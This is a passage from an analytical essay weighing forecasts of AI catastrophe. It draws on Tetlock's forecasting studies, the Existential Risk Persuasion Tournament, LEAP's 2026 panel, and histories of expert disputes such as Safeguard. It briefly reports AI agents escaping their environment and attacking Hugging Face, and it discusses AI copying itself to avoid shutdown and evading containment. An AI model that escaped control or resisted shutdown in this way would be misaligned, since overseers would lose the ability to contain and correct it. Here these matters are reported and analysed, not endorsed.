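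The fullest list of objections is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), though the federation was an interested party, since its chairman, Marvin Goldberger, had opposed Safeguard. The federation's main complaint was that the committee had examined whether Minuteman was vulnerable, the question Wohlstetter raised, but had largely ignored whether Safeguard would protect it. The federation also accused the committee of accepting the Pentagon's assumptions without testing them. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had taken no public part in the debate, called this "over-professionalism", meaning the use of sophisticated techniques on shaky assumptions.

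The procedure also drew objections. One committee member had been a Pentagon official during the debate, and Rathjens had once removed him from a post at another institute. The accused scientists, who did not belong to the society, declined to take part in its inquiry. Their chief opponent was a member. The society's council voted eight to five to release the report, and two of the eight had helped draft it. Philip Morse, the society's first president, protested that the report seemed to deny that scientists could honestly differ about assumptions.

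The society's journal printed letters from both sides in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Douglas Brooks, an operations analyst, thought it disgraceful to judge experts from other fields by the standards of a profession they had never claimed to belong to. The society's vice president, Leslie Edie, answered that astronomers were entitled to criticise Immanuel Velikovsky's theories about the solar system even though Velikovsky never claimed to be an astronomer. Edie's argument is stronger, because anyone who uses a method in public should expect its specialists to check the results. The journal's editor also noted that Rathjens had listed operations analysis as a speciality in a directory of scientists. Brooks is more persuasive about which question mattered. He thought the differences between the calculations had no real significance for deciding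 how much protection Minuteman needed.

The general guidelines that came with the findings were better received. In 1973 the GAO's *Advantages And Limitations Of Computer Simulation In Decision Making* urged the Pentagon to adopt similar guidelines, so that officials would see a study's assumptions and uncertainties along with its results. The Pentagon agreed with the principle but said its existing rules were adequate.

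### A tally by type of claim

| Type of claim | Scientists' judgements that held up | Scientists' judgements that did not | Their critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Bohr on more powerful bombs; opponents of Safeguard on its radars | Bohr, before late 1943, on whether a wartime bomb was possible; Franck's committee on its power | Churchill saw only a bigger bomb; Groves estimated the first bomb's power well |
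| Intelligence | Franck's committee, Szilard, Bethe and Seitz on the Soviet bomb; Rathjens on the mid-1970s | Compton and Oppenheimer on the Soviet bomb | Groves was far too slow on the Soviet bomb; Foster expected a larger Soviet force than appeared |
| Strategic | Opponents of Safeguard on how little it would add | Snow on explosions within ten years; Franck's committee on the need to scatter cities | Wohlstetter was right that silos would become vulnerable, but too early |
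| Political | Bohr and Franck's committee on the arms race; opponents of Safeguard on a treaty | Bohr on how readily states would agree; Einstein on world government | Niebuhr was right about the obstacles to world government |

The treaty in the last row is the scientists' clearest political success. Opponents of missile defence had argued since the early 1960s that the Soviet Union might agree to limit such systems, while some supporters said it never would. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972.

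A success rate calculated from this table would be unreliable. The cases are famous partly because the bomb worked, and scientists who warned about weapons that came to nothing are much harder to find. The entries also overlap, because the same people made several of the claims. Even five independent cases would be too few for a precise estimate. If four of the five forecasts were correct, the usual 95% confidence interval for the forecasters' true success rate would run from 28% to over 99%.

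AI is also harder to predict than the bomb was. Gordin points out that the Americans were asking when one known adversary would copy one device whose details they already had. Hubinger is estimating the effects of a system that nobody has built. The physicists' success with the Soviet bomb is therefore some reason to listen to AI researchers about how soon a rival could copy an existing model, but a much weaker reason to trust them about superintelligence. It is no evidence about their judgement on containing AI, because a bomb does not try to evade the people guarding it.

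The history is more useful for judging proposed remedies. Bohr and Einstein wanted to transform relations between states, and governments refused. The scientists who favoured a treaty on missile defence wanted something much narrower, and many of them had spent years advising presidents or working in the Pentagon and the arms control agency. One treaty is not enough to show that their experience made the difference, but it suggests asking whether an AI researcher who proposes an international agreement has worked on one before. Russell has, but Coxon has not, as far as his published career shows.

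## Checking whether experts in either field can forecast

Someone who has worked on a treaty, as Russell has, should be better at predicting treaties than someone who has not. How much better depends on what they could learn from the work. An experienced firefighter's hunch that a building is about to collapse deserves a lot of trust, but an equally experienced trader's hunch that a share is about to rise deserves very little.

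### When experience improves judgement

Two psychologists who had expected to disagree explained the difference. Gary Klein admired expert intuition. He had studied fire commanders who usually thought of a single plan, checked it in their heads and acted on it successfully. Daniel Kahneman distrusted expert intuition, including his own. As a young man he had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he knew how each would turn out, and went on feeling sure after the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that experience produces reliable intuition only under two conditions:

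1. the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues about what will happen;
2. the person has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses. Public information gives no such signs of where a share price will go, because traders would already have acted on them. A regular environment can still be uncertain; Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular because better moves reliably raise the chance of winning. They put long-term political forecasts at the other extreme, in a "zero-validity environment".

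AI researchers meet both conditions when they predict what the next model will be able to do, since they can soon test their predictions. They get no such feedback about whether a superhuman system would escape control.

Military planners may go a whole career without fighting the kind of war they plan for. Exercises give them feedback, but only about situations somebody thought to include. Kahneman and Klein note that even firefighters lose their advantage in a skyscraper fire where the steel's heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged, because they have not fought such a fire before. Generals would be in the same position against an escaped AI.

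Diplomats learn within days whether a counterpart will accept a clause, but they may need twenty years to learn whether an agreement holds. By then, they can blame many other things if it fails. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of skill and lack of skill "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it. Success at the short-term tasks can make people overconfident about the long-term ones.

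Forecasts of human extinction get no feedback, and the feedback on smaller dangers can mislead. If a warning prompts a company to fix a fault, nothing bad happens and the person who gave the warning seems to have been wrong. A forecaster can also seem right by causing the predicted outcome. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them.

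Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conditions do not count against a forecast that comes with an argument other people can examine. They do apply to bare figures, such as Hubinger's 10%, and to assurances that existing institutions can cope, such as Emil Michael's. Neither Hubinger's nor Michael's confidence helps a listener much, because people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if they have little of it.

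### Tetlock's political experts

Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about political forecasts comes largely from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose book *Expert Political Judgment* appeared in 2005. Tetlock recruited about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved forecasting. As Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock typically gave them three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election, and asked how likely each was. The project ran for almost 20 years so that he could compare the forecasts with what happened.

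*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the total at about 28,000 predictions. The Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361, roughly three times as many, probably because each question had three outcomes. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events that someone calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the person gives high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't.

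The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Simple rules that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did best. Undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, which popular accounts tend to leave out.

The experts were hardly more accurate inside their own fields than outside them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists "struggled to out-perform trespassers from other fields". Gardner and Tetlock conclude that attentive readers of a good newspaper can forecast political events about as well as people with doctorates or professorships. So if a retired ambassador says that AI researchers are naive to expect China to sign a treaty, the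 ambassador's career is only a weak reason to accept the forecast.

This does not make the AI researchers any better at forecasting. The experts Tetlock tested outside their own fields also did badly, and they were mostly political and economic experts forecasting on one another's subjects. Tetlock also tested only forecasting, which is just one kind of knowledge. An ambassador may be poor at predicting whether China will sign an agreement but very good at explaining what Chinese negotiators have refused before and why, and a computer scientist would be foolish to ignore that.

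The questions were hard, and some economists think this made the design unfair to the experts. It left out easy questions that an expert would have got right, such as whether the economy would grow by a million per cent. Participants answered quickly and anonymously, with little at stake. Most of the forecasts looked one to five years ahead, so they are little evidence of how well experts can predict next week or the year 2100.

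Better forecasters differed from worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called the worse group hedgehogs, because they knew one big thing and applied it everywhere. The better group, the foxes, drew on many sources, doubted grand theories and changed their minds more readily. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made no such difference. A listener can look for this style of thinking without knowing the subject. Someone who answers every question about AI with the rule that intelligence always wins, or that states never give up an advantage, is reasoning like a hedgehog.

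Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, and then asked again after splitting the possible outcomes into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes, who could imagine each scenario too vividly. Someone who lists a dozen ways that AI might destroy humanity, and judges each separately, could overestimate the total risk in the same way.

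### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 they estimated the chances that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes to national borders. By 2022 he could score all of these forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 90% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. When the specialists said a country was more likely than not to get the bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no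 advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others.

It therefore matters which part of international affairs a critic knows. Predicting which countries will build a dangerous technology is fairly close to what the proliferation specialists did well. But there were only four of these specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

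The participants in 1997 also estimated the chance of nuclear war in the next 25 years. The proliferation specialists' average was 11%, and the others' was 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. But if one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that, in general, a sudden catastrophe will ruin the record of the best forecasters if they thought it less likely than ordinary people did. Before the catastrophe, those forecasters will seem the most reliable judges of its likelihood.

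### Failed predictions about AI

AI pioneers have a long record of overestimating how fast their field would progress. Herbert Simon, whose definition of intuition Kahneman and Klein use, was also a founder of AI research. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists, and many cannot find enough. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of reading images and was wrong about the timing. He was an authority on image recognition, and software now helps read many scans. But radiologists also talk to doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility, and hospitals change slowly. Hinton knew much less about hospitals than about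 neural networks. This matters when weighing his warnings of AI catastrophe, because he does not work in armies or governments either.

Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat every human, because doing so would take general intelligence. The machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. In 2022 Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. By the next year, models trained mainly on text could easily answer questions about such situations.

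Famous cases like these, or like the physicists', are not enough to calculate a success rate. They do show that people with distinguished careers in AI have made large errors in both directions. To compare forecasters properly, someone has to ask them all the same questions in advance and score every answer.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, did this from June to October 2022 with 169 people from two groups. The domain experts had worked or published on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. The superforecasters had proved unusually accurate at short-range forecasts across many subjects.

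The superforecasters earned their name in tournaments such as the one that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of its questions were about political events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. The superforecasters have a real record on such questions, but a forecast of human extinction by 2100 falls outside both the time range and the probability range.

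Participants forecast alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. Some of the prize money went to people who wrote persuasive arguments or correctly guessed what others would predict, because a correct forecast of human extinction could not be rewarded afterwards. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

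The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among domain experts and 1% among superforecasters. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was about 3%, eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

After four months of argument, hardly any participants had changed their views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory requires. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they ran little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about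 AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

The 3% is not the considered view of AI researchers in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long taken AI risk seriously. Half the experts dropped out, and the rest may have been unusually interested in the end of the world.

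The superforecasters had weaknesses too. McCluskey recalled that many of them thought recent progress in AI was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. They were forecasting a few months before ChatGPT was released. One doubted that an AI could ever understand causes, until McCluskey pointed him to existing research on the problem.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. In a companion survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, because the experts had already considered the matter and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect would be enough to produce an eightfold gap.

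### Scoring the short-range forecasts

The participants answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI systems then achieved.

| Result that occurred | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
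| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress surprised both groups, but superforecasters more than experts. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four results depended on the same general improvement in AI models, so together they provide closer to one or two questions' worth of evidence.

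Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did much worse. Their average score would have put them around the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

The questions about climate technology suggest why the experts did better on AI. Participants expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and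 the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, but experts seem to expect fast progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate when progress was fast.

The scores don't show whether people who underestimated AI also underestimated the danger from it. The questions that the institute could score concern capability, and most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100. They disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of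 the long-term risks.

Waiting until 2100 would not help much. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then, and the experts gave it 97%. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio will be 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence for the superforecasters over the experts.

The institute did find that the median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. That is a good reason to give more weight to a large group's median forecast than to any one person's, even someone as well placed as Hubinger.

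### Two months of argument

Participants in the tournament had to spread their attention over dozens of questions, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a narrower study. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and talked to one another for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

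A group worried about AI and a group of sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

The organisers also asked participants to find cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. Suppose a sceptic at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030. The sceptic might move to 3.37% if it does and to 0.41% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the two forecasts still average 1%, as they should. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and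 avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

They did not disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work. The differences were further along:

- how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in everything;
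- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The last two overlap heavily with what the military and diplomatic critics claim to know. If strategists could show how hard it is to kill everyone, or how governments react to a frightening new weapon, they might change both groups' views more than another AI benchmark would.

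These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. However, the groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

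The two groups do not represent their professions, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists suggested the worried participants. The label "sceptic" can also mislead, since one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of disaster.

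### Estimates from 2026

Both of those projects are more than three years old, which is a long time in AI. The institute now runs a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as a carefully chosen group of 339 experts who make precise forecasts every month.

In the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

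| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the longer-term risk by five. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first frighten governments into acting.

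Hubinger gave a more than 10% chance that everyone would die within a decade, while the median expert gave 5% for a much smaller catastrophe by 2050, even with rapid progress. But even the panel's lower figures do not support telling people that there is nothing to worry about. Experts put the chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 at 62%, superforecasters at 70%, and the public at 35%.

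The panel also forecasts what governments will do. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it is probably still some evidence about whether governments will react to danger.

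An earlier wave covered security and geopolitics, the subjects on which critics most often call AI researchers naive. The panel cannot test that charge directly because it has no separate groups of officers or diplomats. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between these professions on the early questions, which were mainly about AI's progress and its effects on society. If the computer scientists were unusually naive about how institutions adopt technology, their forecasts should have differed from those of the economists and policy researchers.

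### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to estimate a risk. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past cases of AI destroying a civilisation. The second is to calculate from well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they argue that a judgement expressed as a number is still only a personal judgement.

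Narayanan and Kapoor added that nobody can demonstrate skill at forecasting events this rare. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009, and one who said 0.38% will get about 0.00001. Both are nearly perfect, and the difference would be negligible once averaged with scores on thousands of easier questions. They also think that a government owes citizens a better reason than such a forecast when it restricts what they may do.

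Narayanan helped write the paper that introduced LEAP, along with Tetlock, so he is not against forecasting in general. He objects to treating a probability of extinction as if it had the same standing as a forecast that can be checked. The tournament's results support his objection. Groups that were about equally accurate on the questions with known answers differed eightfold on extinction by AI. In the later project, where the organisers had chosen people for their disagreement, the difference was more than a hundredfold.

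The usual reply is that people who choose to do nothing also assume a probability. Suppose a loss L has probability p, and a safety measure that costs C would reduce that probability by a fraction r. The measure is worth its cost when p × r × L is greater than C, so anyone who rejects it as too expensive is assuming that p is less than C ÷ (r × L).

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, which is less than ten years of the world's output, and that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $100 billion, it is worth adopting when p is above 0.1%. The sceptics' 0.12% is just above that and the worried group's 20% is far above it, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the measure costs $10 trillion, p has to be above 10%, and only the worried group would adopt it.

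This reply shows that policymakers cannot avoid the question, but it doesn't improve the available answers. It can also be abused, because anyone who sets L high enough can justify almost any measure, even with a tiny p. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, but by choosing policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones, and without restricting AI development based on a guess. The calculation supports them on measures with small downsides. On measures with large downsides, such as a long international halt, a government has to judge the probability whether it adopts the measure or rejects it.

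Gardner and Tetlock make the same point about buildings. They recommend preparing for surprises instead of trying to predict them all. An earthquake in New Zealand in 2011 killed fewer than 200 people, while a somewhat larger one in Haiti the year before killed hundreds of thousands, largely because New Zealand had built for earthquakes. But how strong to make a skyscraper still depends on how likely a big earthquake is, which geologists can estimate from past earthquakes. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting power grids from an escaped AI needs a similar estimate, but for now it has to get one from people who disagree as widely as these forecasters do.

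## Deciding what building a technology adds to judging its dangers

When forecasters disagree this widely, people naturally turn to those who build the technology, because they have evidence that nobody else has. Most of that evidence is about what AI systems can do and how they fail, with much less about how the rest of the world will respond to them.

### What the makers can see

AI companies test a model for weeks or months before outsiders can use it, often without the safeguards that customers get, and they keep some models to themselves. When something goes wrong, their engineers can read the records. OpenAI's agents escaped the environment the company had built for them and then attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing part of its work on its most advanced models. The public learned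 of the attack, but OpenAI's staff could also find out what the agents were trying to do and which barrier had failed.

In the same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This claim is about their own workplaces, so it deserves considerable weight. One signatory, Dawn Song, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

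The people who build a technology also know best which safeguards exist. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, he was describing his own job. An outsider who assumes that the companies must have a plan is only guessing. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan therefore deserves more trust than his 10% figure, which depends on many things he does not work on.

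Even insiders who see a model early may not know what the next one will do. Another signatory, Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that its progress still surprises her every few months, however often she updates her predictions. Someone with well-calibrated predictions would be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. Chan's remark is good evidence that AI has moved fast, but it also suggests that insiders can forecast their own field poorly, as Oppenheimer did with the Soviet bomb.

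The people who build AI also have no experience with the systems that the gravest warnings describe. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about how self-improving AI would turn out. When OpenAI's engineers study an escape by a current model, they learn something about control, but they have no records from a superintelligence.

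This may be why people with similar experience give such different figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two estimates higher than Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure doesn't carry that condition, so some of the gap between the two may not be real disagreement. But anyone who trusts an estimate because the person giving it has worked at a leading company would have to accept all three.

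### What building does not teach

In 1930 the engineer Thomas Midgley inhaled Freon, a refrigerant he had helped to invent, and breathed it out over a candle to show an audience of chemists that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that gases of this kind drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Midgley knew Freon as well as anyone, but the danger came from millions of people using such gases in refrigerators and spray cans.

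Much of what matters about AI will happen in hospitals, banks, ministries and armies. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, although they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

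Hinton's mistake about radiologists is the sort of error Kapoor and his co-authors have in mind, since he judged the software fairly well but misjudged the hospitals. For similar reasons, AI researchers were surprised by how slowly armies adopted autonomous weapons. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. People who build AI spend much of their time on the first kind, such as programming and mathematics, so they could easily overestimate how well the same model would run a ministry or deceive an experienced diplomat.

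Their argument works best for harms that depend on somebody choosing to use AI. A hospital has to buy a system, test it, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, which gives people time to notice problems. An escaped system does not need anyone to adopt it. Hugging Face did not choose to use the agents that attacked it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could answer that an attacker still has to get past a society's defences, and they call society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. Building models does little to show whether those defences would hold, which is again the question of containment.

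Organisations can also change quickly when they have to. Ukraine's army reorganised around small drones within about three years because it was fighting for survival. People who build a technology may therefore be right to expect rapid change in armies at war, even if they are wrong to expect it in hospitals.

### How a maker can learn a second field

Harry Collins and Robert Evans introduced the terms contributory and interactional expertise, and they explain both in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as training a neural network or negotiating a treaty. People acquire it by doing the work alongside those who already can. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. People acquire it by spending a long time with practitioners. Reading is not enough, because published papers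 leave out much of what specialists know, including which results they privately distrust.

Collins tested the idea on himself. Since the 1970s he had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he could not have built a detector. In 2006 he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same set of technical questions, and nine specialists compared their answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins's were.

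An AI researcher could learn deterrence or arms control in this way, by working with strategists for several years, taking part in their exercises and having them criticise drafts. The researcher would then know enough to notice when an argument about AI depends on something strategists think is false, though not enough to be a strategist. Russell went further and contributed to arms control himself, through his work on verifying the nuclear test ban. A general could likewise learn to talk about AI by spending time in a laboratory.

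Listeners cannot run Collins's test, but they can look for signs of what it measures. An AI researcher has probably learned to speak strategists' language if they argue with the researcher about details rather than repeatedly explaining what a second strike is. Another good sign is that the researcher can say what the specialists disagree about, since newcomers tend to know only a field's conclusions.

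People without any credentials may have practical knowledge that a technology's maker lacks. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials at first expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, based on what scientists knew about caesium in clay soils. But plants kept taking up caesium from the acid, peaty soil of the hills, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that scientists had also ignored the farmers' knowledge. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep into small plots, although farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned in, and they later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Similarly, a shift supervisor may know more than either the AI researcher or the general about how an AI system would disrupt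 a port or a hospital.

To gain interactional expertise, people also need a community of practitioners to learn from. Such communities exist for deterrence, treaty inspection and network defence, but not for containing superhuman AI.

### Missile accuracy and the certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance of American nuclear missiles for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) and found that its makers were no surer of the technology than other people, though they might be expected to be. Missile accuracy mattered a great deal in disputes such as the one over Safeguard, where the number of missiles that would survive an attack depended partly on how accurate the attacker's warheads were.

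Engineers who designed missile guidance systems knew where the official accuracy figures came from. Test missiles flew from California to a Pacific lagoon, but in a war they would fly north over the Arctic, where the Earth's gravity varies in slightly different ways. Nobody had fired one along a wartime route at a real target. People who managed the missile programmes, or whose plans depended on them, mostly treated the figures as facts. A third group doubted that missiles would hit their targets at all. It included opponents of nuclear weapons and supporters of bombers, a rival technology.

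MacKenzie graphed uncertainty about a technology against distance from the work of making it. Uncertainty starts fairly high among the makers, dips among committed people one step away, and rises again among outsiders and rivals. He called the dip the certainty trough. He sketched the line based on his interviews rather than measuring it, so it is only a pattern to look for.

To apply the trough to AI, a listener has to decide who counts as a maker, which depends on the claim. Teams that train models produce the knowledge about capability. Alignment and security researchers produce the knowledge about control, and an engineer who makes models run faster mostly takes their findings on trust, much as a missile programme's managers did with findings about accuracy. Executives, investors, large customers and the officials who buy AI are one step further from both kinds of knowledge. Emil Michael,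 whose department buys AI and who was confident that existing institutions could mitigate its harms, would fit the trough, but a single official is weak evidence for it.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite MacKenzie and conclude from a survey that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. Their evidence does not really show this. They questioned AI researchers and compared some of the answers with polls of the British public, but they did not question the managers, investors and buyers in between, whom the trough is about. They also asked more about benefits, risks and worries than about certainty. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, which is some evidence for a trough, but they were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7%, compared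 with 4% elsewhere), which counts against one.

Even if AI does fit the pattern, a maker's uncertainty can lower or raise an estimate of danger. Doubt that the next model will be superhuman lowers it, while doubt that the model's safeguards will work raises it. The trough is a reason to be wary of confidence from people who depend on a technology without making it, such as an investor who is certain that AI will transform everything within five years or a buyer who is certain that it will always obey.

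### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

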